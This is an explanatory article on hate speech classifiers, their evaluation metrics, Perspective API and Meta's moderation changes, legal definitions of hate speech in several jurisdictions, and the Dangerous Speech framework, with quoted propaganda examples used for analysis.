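# Hate speech detection classifiers: features, datasets and the difficulty of separating hate from dangerous speech

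## How a hate speech classifier works and how it is scored

A hate speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of content, usually a short text, is hate speech. Social media companies, forum operators and newspapers with comment sections use classifiers because people post far more than moderators could read. Researchers use them to measure how much abuse circulates online and to check what AI language models write. Hate speech here means expression that attacks or demeans people because of a group identity such as religion, ethnicity or gender. Dangerous speech means expression that can make its audience more likely to commit violence against another group or to condone it. The two categories only partly overlap, so a program that detects one may miss the other.

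### From post to decision

Suppose someone writes "Those people are ruining our town" under a news article about a new refugee hostel. The platform passes the sentence to its classifier, which first converts it into numbers. Older designs calculate features, which are measurable properties of the text, such as how often each word occurs or how negative the wording is. Newer designs, built on neural networks, split the text into words and fragments of words and replace each with a long list of numbers. Both designs produce a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means the text more closely resembles the posts that people labelled hateful during the classifier's development.

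Someone must choose a threshold, the score at which the platform acts. Many systems need more than one. For example, a platform might remove everything scoring 0.95 or higher, send anything between 0.60 and 0.95 to a human reviewer, and leave the rest alone. If the sentence about the town scores 0.62, it goes to a reviewer, who can open the article and see who "those people" are. If the lower of the two thresholds were 0.65, the sentence would stay up without review.

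Working systems follow this outline with some variations. Discourse, which makes forum software, offered a plugin that let administrators set thresholds for warning authors before they posted and for flagging published posts to moderators. According to expert testimony to an Australian royal commission on antisemitism, reported by the legal magazine LSJ, YouTube screens videos automatically and queues borderline material for human review before the public sees it. Platforms distinguish proactive detection, in which software scans posts without waiting for a complaint, from reactive enforcement, in which a user's report puts a post in the review queue.

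### Learning from labelled examples

Developers collect posts, ask people to label each one as hateful or not, and use a training procedure to find the rule that turns text into a score. In logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, every feature *x* has a weight *w*. The program adds up the weighted features, *z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …*, where *b* is a constant, and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A sum of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88. Training starts from arbitrary weights, compares each score with the human label, and adjusts the weights to narrow the gap. After many passes through the examples, words common in the hateful posts have high weights. A neural network learns from labels by the same kind of correction, but it has millions or billions of weights instead of a few thousand.

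The classifier reproduces the judgments of the people who labelled its training examples, including judgments that its developers did not intend it to learn. Developers test it on labelled posts that they held back from training, so they also score it against human labels.

### Counting the errors

A classifier can be wrong by flagging a harmless post or by passing a hateful one. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful, so flagging harmless posts lowers it. Recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flagged, so passing hateful posts lowers it. Either is easy to maximise alone. Flagging every post gives perfect recall, and flagging only the most blatant slur-filled threats gives near-perfect precision.

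Precision depends heavily on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful. In a set of 1,000,000 posts of which 0.7% are hateful, roughly the share researchers have measured on Twitter, 7,000 posts are hateful and 993,000 are harmless. A classifier that finds 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones would flag 5,600 hateful posts and 19,860 harmless ones, because harmless posts are so much more common. Its precision would be 5,600 out of 25,460, or 22%, so nearly four of every five flags would be mistakes.

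If half of the million posts were hateful, the same classifier would flag 400,000 hateful posts and 10,000 harmless ones, for a precision of almost 98%. A developer who tests on an evenly balanced collection will therefore report a much higher precision than the classifier would achieve on a real platform, where hateful posts are much rarer. Precision falls further for rarer categories. A Meta executive told the Australian commission that roughly 0.02% of content counts as hateful conduct, according to Michael West Media's *How online hate speech slips through the cracks at Meta* (2026). At that prevalence, with the same error rates, fewer than one in a hundred flagged posts would be hateful.

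Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, does not show the problem. The classifier in the example is 97.9% accurate. A program that never flags anything is useless, but it is 99.3% accurate because it is right about every harmless post. The table below compares both with a hypothetical third case, in which the platform raises the threshold, recall falls to 50%, and wrong flags fall to 0.2% of harmless posts.

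| Per 1,000,000 posts, 7,000 of them hateful | Original threshold | Higher threshold | Never flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 5,600 | 3,500 | 0 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 19,860 | 1,986 | 0 |
| Precision | 22% | 64% | undefined |
| Recall | 80% | 50% | 0% |
| F1 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0 |
| Macro F1 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 97.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |

The F1 score in the table is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier needs both high precision and high recall to get a high F1. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each category, here hateful and harmless, with equal weight given to each. This keeps the much larger harmless category from dominating the score, as it does with accuracy, but macro F1 can still make a poor classifier look better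 than it is. The program that never flags anything gets 0.50 because its F1 is nearly 1 on harmless posts and 0 on hateful ones.

All of these figures apply to a single threshold, while average precision covers the whole range. The tester ranks posts from the highest score to the lowest, notes the precision at each hateful post, and averages those values. If a collection holds two hateful posts and the classifier ranks them first and fourth, the precisions are 1 and 2/4, and average precision is 0.75. The measure is well suited to rare categories because an abundance of harmless posts does not raise the score. Random ranking yields a value close to the prevalence, about 0.007 in the example above.

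Choosing a threshold is a judgment that depends on what a platform does with flagged posts. The higher threshold in the table flags almost 18,000 fewer harmless posts than the lower one but misses another 2,100 hateful ones. A platform that deletes flagged posts automatically has reason to prefer it. One that sends them to reviewers might choose the lower threshold despite its lower precision, if it has enough reviewers to check 25,460 posts and clear most of them.

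### Perspective API

The most widely studied deployed classifier is Perspective API, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a subsidiary of Google. An API is an interface through which other programs can send requests. A newspaper's comment system sends Perspective a comment and gets back scores between 0 and 1 for six attributes: toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attack, insult, profanity and threat. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that its users included the New York Times, Vox Media and the commenting company OpenWeb.

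Perspective's main score measures toxicity rather than hate speech. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to drive people out of a discussion. Swearing at a referee can meet that definition, while a polite argument that some ethnic group deserves fewer rights may not. The identity attack score is closer to hate speech, and some researchers use it as a stand-in while acknowledging the difference. Hartmann and colleagues found that others framed their questions in terms of hate speech or political incivility but then measured toxicity without comment. This mismatch can lead to large errors. In one test they cite, which compared Perspective's scores with human coders' judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

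Even the toxicity labels departed from the published definition, which requires a comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion. The instructions for annotators, the people who label the examples, accepted either condition alone. The resulting score is also easy to misread as a probability. Jigsaw normalised it against a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of such comments on a real forum would be toxic. That share depends on how common toxic comments are on the forum.

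Researchers still came to depend on Perspective, mostly for practical reasons. It was free, answered in about a tenth of a second, covered 18 languages and accepted raw sentences. Jigsaw documented it better than most companies document commercial systems. Once well-known benchmarks had adopted it, later researchers needed it to compare their results with earlier ones. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or examined the service. Of these, 83 tested Perspective, 140 used it as a measuring instrument, and 18 critiqued it. Among the 140, 50 studied online discussion, 29 filtered the text used to train language models, and 61 evaluated such models.

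Perspective was a poor standard because its owner, Jigsaw, could change it without notice. After Jigsaw silently retrained the model, other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. Some developers trained a model on Perspective's labels and then graded it with Perspective, which made Perspective's errors harder to see because a model that repeated them still scored well.

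Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and the company offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, which researchers can still use for comparison but not to score new texts. There is no obvious replacement, because Detoxify, the most used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw published and so reflects the same concept of toxicity.

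### Platforms after Meta's change of course

Large platforms build their own classifiers and publish only summaries of how they perform. For years Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, emphasized its proactive rate, which is the share of the posts it acted on that it found before any user complained. Proto Thema (2020) reported that this rate reached 94.5% for hate speech on Facebook in the second quarter of 2020, when the company acted on 22.5 million items. TikTok told the Australian commission that its rate in that country was 98% in early 2026, across all its rules. The proactive rate does not measure recall, because it leaves out hateful posts that the platform never acted on. If a platform removes ten posts and its software found nine of them, its proactive rate is 90%, even if thousands of hateful posts remain online.

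In January 2025 Meta narrowed its proactive scanning to illegal and severe material, such as terrorism and child sexual exploitation, and began to rely on user reports for most other violations, including hateful posts. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the company would also "tune our content filters to require much higher confidence before taking down content", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation*. This meant raising its thresholds, giving up recall to gain precision. Meta had some reason to do this, since it estimated in its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes. It also reported halving its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, partly by switching off automated systems that erred too often.

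Facebook acted on 3.4 million items of hateful content in the first quarter of 2025, which Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) called the lowest figure since 2018. Information Age reported figures put to the Australian commission that show removals on Facebook falling 79%, from 5.8 million items in the last quarter of 2024 to 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. Removals on Instagram fell from 7.4 million to 2 million. Asked for a plausible explanation, Meta's director of core policy, Benjamin Good, replied "I truly don't know", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

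Fewer mistaken removals can account for only part of this. Even if two in ten removals had been wrong, eliminating all of those mistakes would have cut the total by only 20%. The rest must come from some mix of hateful posts that Meta no longer catches, posts that its loosened rules now permit, and any change in what people write. Meta's main reply to its critics is that the measured prevalence of violating content has stayed largely steady. But prevalence covers only violations of the current rules, so it excludes posts that stay up because Meta has reclassified them as acceptable. Meta did concede the trade-off for violent and graphic content, which has its own policy. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributed a rise in such content on Facebook to the company's efforts to reduce mistakes.

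Since late 2025 Meta has also published its precision, which it defines as correct removals out of all removals. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the average at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures cover every kind of violation, and some removals follow human review, so they do not measure the precision of a hate speech classifier alone. Meta's regular measures do not include recall.

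Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are taking over work from both the older classifiers and human reviewers. *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (heise online, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that they had already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and that Meta wants them to handle 90% of tasks for certain kinds of content by the end of 2026. Appeals are getting less human review too. In *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, Constantin (2026) reported that people whose accounts Meta deleted by mistake often found only more AI to appeal to. Meta was also starting to use AI to measure prevalence, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the models that enforce the rules miss the same hate speech as the models that estimate how much got through, the estimate will leave it out, much as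 Perspective's errors went undetected when Perspective did the grading.

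## What counts as hate speech

Prevalence, precision and recall depend on how hate speech is defined, and lawmakers, companies and researchers define it differently. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) identified two conditions that recur across laws, platform policies and academic definitions. The text must target someone because of a protected characteristic, which is a trait the rule specifies, such as religion or ethnicity, and it must express hostility or contempt. Definitions differ on which traits count, how severe the attack must be, and whether intention or likely effect matters.

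### Five definitions

The UN Strategy and Plan of Action on Hate Speech, launched by Secretary-General António Guterres in 2019, defines hate speech very broadly, as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of who they are. It lists religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent and gender, followed by "other identity factor". The speaker need not intend harm. This breadth is workable because the definition does not determine what states should punish. Under the UN's 2020 guidance, states must prohibit incitement, may restrict some less severe speech, and should leave the rest legal and respond to it by other means.

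Norway punishes only serious hate speech. Section 185 of its Penal Code makes it a crime to threaten or insult someone publicly, or to promote hatred, persecution or contempt towards them, because of their ethnic or national origin, skin colour, religion or belief, disability, sexual orientation, or gender identity or expression. The maximum penalty is three years in prison. Sex is not on the list, so the section does not cover contempt for women as such. The speaker must act with intent or gross negligence, but judges interpret the words as an average person would in context, according to the Council of Europe's *Measures to address hate speech based on sexual orientation, gender identity* (2026), a review of Norwegian law and practice.

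The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2020-184-A* (2020) illustrates the threshold for criminal hate speech. In a Facebook group of about 20,000 members, a pensioner had told a 20-year-old commentator of Somali origin to go back to Somalia and called her a "corrupt cockroach". Under Norwegian law, only "qualifiedly insulting" statements are criminal, meaning those that support violations of people's integrity or seriously degrade a group's dignity. The court upheld the conviction, with a suspended sentence of 24 days and a fine of 25,000 kroner. It also repeated from its earlier cases that people may normally criticise Islam or immigration policy, even insultingly, but that a serious attack on Muslims or immigrants themselves can be a crime.

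South Africa's main rule is civil, so courts typically order an apology or damages instead of prison. Section 10 of its Equality Act bars words based on a prohibited ground if someone could reasonably read them as showing a clear intention both to promote hatred and to be harmful or incite harm. The grounds include pregnancy, language and conscience, and courts can recognise others, for instance where discrimination on that basis causes systemic disadvantage. This wording comes from the Constitutional Court's judgment in *Qwelane v South African Human Rights Commission and Another* (2021). Jon Qwelane, a newspaper columnist, had praised Robert Mugabe's hostility to homosexuals and asked how soon someone would demand to marry an animal. The court declared the column hate speech although it contained no call for violence.

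The same judgment explains why the test is objective. Relying on the target's feelings would let trivial complaints restrict speech too much, while relying on the speaker's private intention would set too high a bar for claimants in a civil case. Judges therefore ask what a reasonable reader who knows the circumstances could take the words to show. A separate criminal statute, South Africa's *Prevention and Combating of Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act, 2023* (2023), has not yet come into force. *South Africa's Hate Crimes and Hate Speech Act Could Finally Come Into Force* (De Barros, 2026) says this could happen in 2027.

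Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy uses lists of attacks in two tiers instead of a general standard of seriousness. Tier 1 includes slurs, comparisons with insects or pathogens, Holocaust denial, and claims that a group are violent criminals. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion and insults about character or intelligence. The policy protects migrants and refugees only from Tier 1 attacks. Some exceptions are very specific. For example, users may call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation, but not because of their religion.

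YouTube's policy bars content that promotes violence or hatred against people because of listed attributes. The list includes immigration status, so migrants have the same formal protection as religious groups. It also includes veteran status, which Meta's list does not. YouTube makes exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific and artistic material.

| Definition | Target | Protected characteristic | Attack | Intent or likely effect |
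|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Strategy | Person or group | Open list | Any attack, or pejorative or discriminatory language | Not required |
| Norway, section 185 | Person or group, not a topic | Closed list, without sex | Threat, serious insult, or promotion of hatred, persecution or contempt | Intent or gross negligence; no proof of effect |
| South Africa, section 10 | Any person | Long list, which courts can extend | Harmful words or incitement to harm, together with promotion of hatred | Apparent clear intention, judged by a reasonable reader |
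| Meta | People, not concepts or institutions | Closed list; partial protection for migrants | Listed attacks in two tiers | Intention matters for exceptions; likely effect matters for attacks on beliefs and institutions |
| YouTube | Person or group | Closed list, with immigration status | Promotion of violence or hatred | Purpose matters for exceptions |

### Hate, offence and personal abuse

Language is offensive because of how it is worded, but whether it is hate speech depends on whom the speaker attacks and why. A driver who swears at a traffic jam uses offensive language but attacks nobody. Calling someone a worthless liar is personal abuse, and under most definitions it becomes hate speech only if the speaker does it because the person is, for example, Jewish. Davidson and colleagues used this distinction in a 2017 collection of tweets, with separate labels for hate speech, offensive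 language and neither.

Toxicity, which Perspective scores, also differs from hate speech. Meta bans unsupported claims that one ethnic group is naturally less intelligent than another, even when someone makes them calmly, whereas profanity between friends attacks no protected group.

Personal abuse that is not hate speech can still break other rules. Section 266 of Norway's Penal Code, on reckless behaviour, carries up to two years in prison and applies regardless of the victim's group. Platforms also have separate harassment policies, so a classifier that mislabels a vicious personal attack as hate speech may lead a platform to remove a post it would have removed anyway. The error matters more to researchers counting hate speech, because it inflates their count.

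### Six hard examples

The table below applies the published wording of each definition to six examples. "Yes" means the example is hate speech under that definition. A court or moderator with more context could reach a different conclusion.

| Example | UN | Norway | South Africa | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | No | No | No | No | No |
| "That party's supporters are idiots" | Arguable | No | Unlikely | No | No |
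| A slur quoted in order to condemn it | No | No | No | No, if the intention is clear | No, if the context is clear |
| "Immigrants committed 8% of the city's robberies" | Depends on framing | No | Unlikely | No | Depends on framing |
| A calm proposal to deport a religious group | Yes | Arguable | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| "Journalists are vermin" | Arguable | No | Arguable | No | No |

The Dangerous Speech Project, a research organisation founded by Susan Benesch, points out in its practical guide that "I hate you" is not hate speech because it refers to no group. "I hate Muslims" does refer to one, but it is unclear whether Meta bans it. Meta listed "I hate" and "I despise" as examples of banned contempt until it loosened its rules in January 2025. It still states in the policy's introduction that it removes expressions of contempt or disgust, but the detailed list now covers only statements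 that a group makes the speaker sick, such as "make me vomit". Two careful annotators could therefore label the same post differently under this policy.

Insulting a party's supporters is hateful in the everyday sense, but none of the closed lists includes political affiliation. The UN's "other identity factor" might include it. In South Africa, someone could try to argue that it counts as "belief", but would still have to show that calling the supporters "idiots" conveys a clear intention to cause harm and promote hatred.

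All five definitions can allow people to quote a slur in order to condemn it. South African law expressly protects fair and accurate reporting in the public interest, and Norwegian judges consider the context. Meta allows such quotations and slurs that people use about themselves, but it may remove a post when the purpose is unclear. A classifier therefore has to recognise the speaker's purpose as well as the slur.

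The statistic about robberies is hard to classify because small changes in wording can change whether a claim violates Meta's policy. The policy does not protect groups described as less than half of a larger group, so it does not cover a claim about a small share of immigrants. "Immigrants are murderers" violates the policy as a Tier 1 allegation of violent crime. "Immigrants are thieves" appears to be allowed, because Meta now treats theft as basic criminality, which is in Tier 2, and Tier 2 does not protect migrants. Before the 2025 changes, Meta listed "thieves" in Tier 1. "Somalis are thieves" still violates the policy because both tiers protect national origin.

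The deportation proposal shows that a politely worded statement can still be hate speech. Meta bans calls to exclude people because of their religion, but leaves some room for them in debates about immigration. In Norway much depends on whether judges see a political argument or an attack on people. In 1997 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the leader of a small party whose programme demanded the sterilisation of some people of foreign origin, so a proposal can be criminal even when it appears in a manifesto. In *Conviction for contribution to hateful statements* (2026), the court held that another party leader's hate speech offences warranted 90 days in prison. They included the leader's own statements and encouraging young people to post videos targeting Jews and Somalis.

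Journalists are a group defined by occupation, so only the open-ended definitions might cover them. Meta protects occupation only in combination with a protected characteristic, so it prohibits "Jewish journalists are vermin" but not "journalists are vermin". The definition of dangerous speech has no such restriction and can cover journalists if an audience sees them as a distinct group. A program that detects hate speech perfectly under Meta's definition could therefore correctly ignore a message that puts journalists at risk.

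### Implicit hate speech

Implicit hate speech attacks a group by implication, without slurs or open insults. Mai ElSherief and colleagues studied it in *Latent Hatred* (2021), a dataset of about 22,000 tweets from accounts linked to extremist groups in the United States. They identified 6,346 implicitly hateful tweets and recorded the target of each and a plain statement of what it implied. These statements show how annotators understood the posts, which a "hateful" label alone does not.

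The researchers sorted these tweets into six main categories:

- **White grievance** presents the majority as the real victim of racism, as in a complaint that everyone may be proud of their heritage except white people.
- **Incitement to violence** includes praise for hate groups and displays of the in-group's unity and power. This is wider than incitement in law, since someone who calls a white supremacist group "our brothers" has not urged anyone to do anything.
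- **Inferiority language** implies that one group is worth less than another. An example would be the remark that the nicest towns all happen to have the same kind of people in them.
- **Irony** uses sarcasm or humour to demean, for instance by thanking a minority for its "wonderful contribution" under a report of a murder.
- **Stereotypes and misinformation** associate a group with crime, terrorism or some other negative trait, or spread falsehoods such as Holocaust denial.
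- **Threats and intimidation** include indirect threats to people's rights and opportunities, so a call to end all non-white immigration can belong here.

The categories reflect their source. White grievance, for example, is a central theme of the American far right but would be a poor guide to hostility between two ethnic groups in Ethiopia. Several categories also overlap with ordinary political argument. Someone can complain about a diversity programme because they resent the people it helps or because they think it is badly designed, and they may use the same words either way.

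Courts face the same problem and differ in how much they are willing to infer. Norwegian judges hold that nobody should be punished for an opinion they did not expressly state unless the context makes it reasonably certain. The Constitutional Court of South Africa endorsed considering what words imply as well as what they state. It quoted an earlier judgment that a hateful interpretation is enough if a reasonable person could reach it, even if another might not. An annotator who follows the South African approach would probably mark more implicit posts as hateful than one who follows the Norwegian approach.

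### Free expression and the harm of group vilification

Critics of hate speech rules object first to their vagueness. The Dangerous Speech Project notes that the word "hate" leaves open, for example, how strong the feeling must be and whether the speaker must feel it, spread it or make the target feel hated. Officials can exploit this vagueness. The project lists Hungary, India, Rwanda, Kazakhstan and Bahrain among the countries where authorities have recently misused laws against hateful speech to punish journalists, dissenters or minorities.

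Vague rules can also discourage lawful speech, because cautious people avoid saying anything that might be illegal. Norway's Freedom of Expression Commission reported this objection in 2022 and proposed two clearer versions of section 185, neither of which has become law. The Council of Europe review found that the uncertainty also hurts the people the section should protect. LGBTI people told the reviewers they found it hard to understand what police, prosecutors and courts treat as punishable.

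The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron gives the best-known argument for restricting hate speech even where violence is unlikely. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that people need assurance that others accept them as equal members of society, so that they can walk down a street, open a shop or send a child to school without first having to establish that they belong there. Everyone helps to provide this assurance through ordinary decent behaviour, and those who have it rarely notice it. People who put up posters calling a minority animals or criminals damage this assurance, even if no violence follows, by giving the minority reason to doubt its standing and showing other bigots that they are not alone.

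The Norwegian Facebook case fits this account. The Supreme Court of Norway said that the commentator withdrew from public life for a period after receiving many hateful comments, and that fear of such comments restricts freedom of expression in practice. Speech can therefore be lost whether or not the state intervenes, but neither the case nor Waldron's argument shows how much is lost either way.

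The philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that a democratic majority may legitimately impose an anti-discrimination law on people who oppose it only if those people had the chance to speak against it, however repugnant their reasons. Waldron replied that hate speech laws usually leave opponents a less abusive way to make their case, and that little legitimacy is lost if the laws ban only the most vicious expression. This reply works well for the cockroach comment, since its author could have criticised the commentator's politics instead. It works less well for the calm proposal to deport a religious group, which is already in moderate language and attacks the group's standing more directly than most insults do.

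Waldron separates attacks on people's standing from offence to their feelings or beliefs, so his argument does not defend vague rules. On that view, the South African court was right to remove "hurtful" from the Equality Act, and Norwegian judges are right to let people ridicule a religion while protecting its followers. The argument is harder to extend to private speech. South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal has held that private communications between business associates can be hate speech, as Mail & Guardian's *Private words, public consequences* (2026) reports. But a message that its targets never see, however vile, does much less than a poster to weaken the assurance they have when they walk down the street.

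## What makes speech dangerous

Waldron's argument is about what hate speech does to the people it describes. Dangerous speech does most of its damage by persuading members of one group to accept or commit violence against another, and it can do this even if the victims never see it. Susan Benesch began to study such speech in the early 2000s, after noticing that leaders in very different countries had used similar language in the months and years before mass violence.

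### The parts of the definition

Benesch's definition refers to an increased risk of violence because it is usually impossible to prove that a speech caused a killing. People commit violence for many reasons and do not always understand their own. The Dangerous Speech Project therefore treats the label as an educated guess about how speech is likely to affect others. Speech can be slightly or extremely dangerous, and a mildly dangerous message can prepare people to accept a worse one. Messages that circulate just before violence breaks out are usually the easiest to recognise, since many openly endorse it. Those from months or years earlier tend to be coded and ambiguous.

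Speech can be dangerous if it leads people to condone violence, even if they don't commit it themselves. Few people take part even in large-scale violence, and most of those who do are young men, but their relatives, friends and teachers often approve or look away. A sermon that leads nobody to take up a weapon can still be dangerous if it convinces a town that an attack on its neighbours would be understandable.

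Violence here means physical harm to people. The definition leaves out discrimination, social exclusion and doxing, which is publishing someone's private details to harass them. The project accepts that these are serious harms but finds physical violence easier to measure and agree on. A campaign that drives a minority out of its jobs is therefore not dangerous speech unless it also makes violence more likely.

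The target of dangerous speech must be a group with some characteristic that matters to the audience, whether or not it matters to the people in the group. Religion, ethnicity and class are common examples, and occupation can be enough, but attending the same school is not. Speech against one person usually falls outside the definition unless that person represents a group. Some Pakistanis who called for the killing of Malala Yousafzai attacked her both as an individual and as a leader of supposedly traitorous women.

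### Five elements

The same words can be inflammatory in one place and harmless in another, so the project does not offer a list of dangerous words. It asks analysts who know the language and the society to examine the message, the audience, the context, the speaker and the medium. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are always necessary for speech to be dangerous. In *The Alarming Rise of Dangerous Speech* (Angwin, 2023), Benesch said she knew of no similar framework for hate speech.

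An audience may be susceptible because it is afraid, poor, traumatised by earlier violence or used to obeying authority. Analysts try to predict the effect on the people most likely to act, not on the average listener. Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a government building in Oklahoma in 1995, drew partly on a racist novel in which the characters carry out a similar attack. Most of the novel's readers never carried out a bombing. But if one susceptible reader is enough, almost any inflammatory text with a large readership is at least slightly dangerous, so it is more useful to assess how dangerous a text is than whether it is dangerous at all.

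Context includes past violence between the groups, competition for land or water, and laws that put one group at risk. In Pakistan, the law treats the beliefs of the Ahmadi, a religious minority, as blasphemous. In 2014, a teenager walked into a police station and shot dead an Ahmadi man in custody. Where the state does so little to protect a minority, people who hear the group denounced have less reason to expect punishment for attacking its members.

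Speakers can draw influence from office, fame or charisma, but also from being a trusted friend, which matters on messaging services. An anonymous message can be dangerous too. The medium affects how many people a message reaches and how readily they believe it. Only 1.1% of people in Myanmar had internet access in 2012, but within four years half the population had mobile phones, most with free access to Facebook. For many people Facebook was the whole internet, and they had few other sources to check false stories about the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, against. The language of a message can also affect how people receive it. Several Kenyans told Benesch that they heard messages in English or Kiswahili with their heads, but messages in their mother tongue with their hearts.

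A video that spread in India in 2017 shows how these elements combine. A Pakistani charity had staged a kidnapping to raise awareness of child abduction, and its film ended with the child's safe return. Someone cut the ending and the charity's name, and added a claim that child kidnappers were at work in India. The altered video reached parents already frightened by similar rumours. Friends and relatives sent it through WhatsApp, which then had 200 million users in the country. Mobs killed 33 people in India between January 2017 and July 2018 as such rumours circulated. Many of those who forwarded the clip were sincerely trying to warn others.

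### Five hallmarks

Dangerous messages from different countries and centuries often justify violence in the same few ways, which the project calls hallmarks. The best known is dehumanization. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979 and killed more than a million people, called their enemies "microbes" and warned that these microbes would rot the country from within. Such comparisons make killing seem less serious and even like a remedy, since people exterminate pests and cut out infections. Speakers can also make enemies seem stronger than humans by describing them as demons.

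"Accusation in a mirror" makes violence seem necessary, rather than just acceptable as dehumanization does. The speaker accuses another group of planning the violence that the speaker's own side intends or hopes to commit. The name comes from an anonymous propaganda manual found in Rwanda after the 1994 genocide, in which members of the Hutu majority killed at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. Léon Mugesera, a Hutu politician, used the technique in a November 1992 speech, telling his audience that "they only want to exterminate us: they have no other aim."

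Another hallmark of dangerous speech is presenting a group as a threat to the purity or integrity of the audience's own. A 1931 cartoon in the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer* showed a worm with a stereotypically Jewish face inside a rotten apple. The supposed threat may be to a culture or way of life, so the speaker need not predict a physical attack.

Claims that outsiders are attacking women and girls can incite violence partly because many societies expect men to protect women and girls whatever it takes. In 1921, white mobs in Tulsa, Oklahoma, destroyed the homes of Black residents after a report that a Black man had assaulted a white woman there.

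The last hallmark is questioning the loyalty of people in the speaker's own group, which a speaker can do without mentioning the other group. In December 1990 the Rwandan newspaper *Kangura* published the "Hutu Ten Commandments", which called Hutus traitors if they had romantic or business relationships with Tutsis. During the genocide, killers also murdered Hutus who helped Tutsis or seemed to want to.

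Every example of dangerous speech that the project has found contains at least one hallmark, but a hallmark is not enough to make a message dangerous. People often compare each other to animals without making violence more likely. The hallmarks also come largely from speech that preceded atrocities, so they show what that rhetoric has in common but not how often the same rhetoric leads to no violence. No particular hallmark is necessary, either. The psychologist Paul Bloom, for example, argues that cruelty often depends on seeing the victims as human, since only humans can feel humiliated.

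### Is dangerous speech a kind of hate speech?

In an interview with Rukmini S. of The Hindu, Benesch called dangerous speech "a subset of hate speech" because some hate speech does not seem to increase the risk of violence. That reason shows only that hate speech is not always dangerous. Dangerous speech would be a subset only if all of it were hateful, and in the same answer Benesch gave an example that is not hateful, a claim that another group is planning an attack. *Countering Dangerous Speech* (Benesch, 2014) also links the two, describing "inflammatory hate speech" as a catalyst for mass killings. The Dangerous Speech Project now says that the two categories "overlap only partly".

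Suppose a villager writes, falsely, "The families across the river have bought petrol and will burn our houses on Friday." Everyone in the village knows that those families belong to a religious minority. The message could lead the villagers to attack them before Friday, yet it contains no insult, contempt or call to action. A Norwegian court would struggle to find a serious insult or promotion of hatred in it. Meta bans claims that a religious group are violent criminals, but the villager accuses particular families and never mentions their religion.

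Counting every frightening falsehood about a minority as hate speech would not be enough to defend the subset view, because a true warning can start the same violence. If the families really had bought petrol for an attack, the message would be just as likely to provoke an attack on them and their innocent neighbours. A definition of hate speech broad enough to include that message would also cover honest reports of danger. The Social Science Research Council notes that some scholars have proposed narrower terms because of such difficulties with the word "hate". One is fear speech, which is meant to make an audience afraid of an ethnic or religious group. Researchers have since built separate datasets for it.

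Some dangerous speech targets groups that hate speech rules don't protect. In the Soviet Union, Communist leaders justified violence against kulaks, landowning peasants who resisted collectivisation, by saying "it's them or us". Norway, Meta and YouTube do not include class in their lists of protected characteristics. The Hutus whom *Kangura* called traitors would also have lacked protection, because the newspaper attacked them for their friendships and sympathies rather than their ethnicity. Such messages can be hateful in the everyday sense, so a broader list would bring them within hate speech rules. The villager's warning would still fall outside those rules, which makes it a better reason to reject the subset view.

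Hate speech and dangerous speech still overlap a lot. Calling a minority cockroaches is both hateful and dangerous when the audience already fears that minority. Shouting the same word at a stranger on an empty street is hate speech, but there is no audience to persuade. The Supreme Court of Norway upheld the conviction over the "corrupt cockroach" comment without needing to find that the comment was likely to lead anyone to commit violence.

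### Incitement in law

Dangerous speech is not a crime in any country, and the project does not want it to become one. The closest legal category is incitement. Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 UN treaty, requires states to ban the advocacy of hatred based on nationality, race or religion when it incites people to discrimination, hostility or violence. The article covers more kinds of harm than Benesch's definition but fewer groups and, unlike hers, requires advocacy of hatred.

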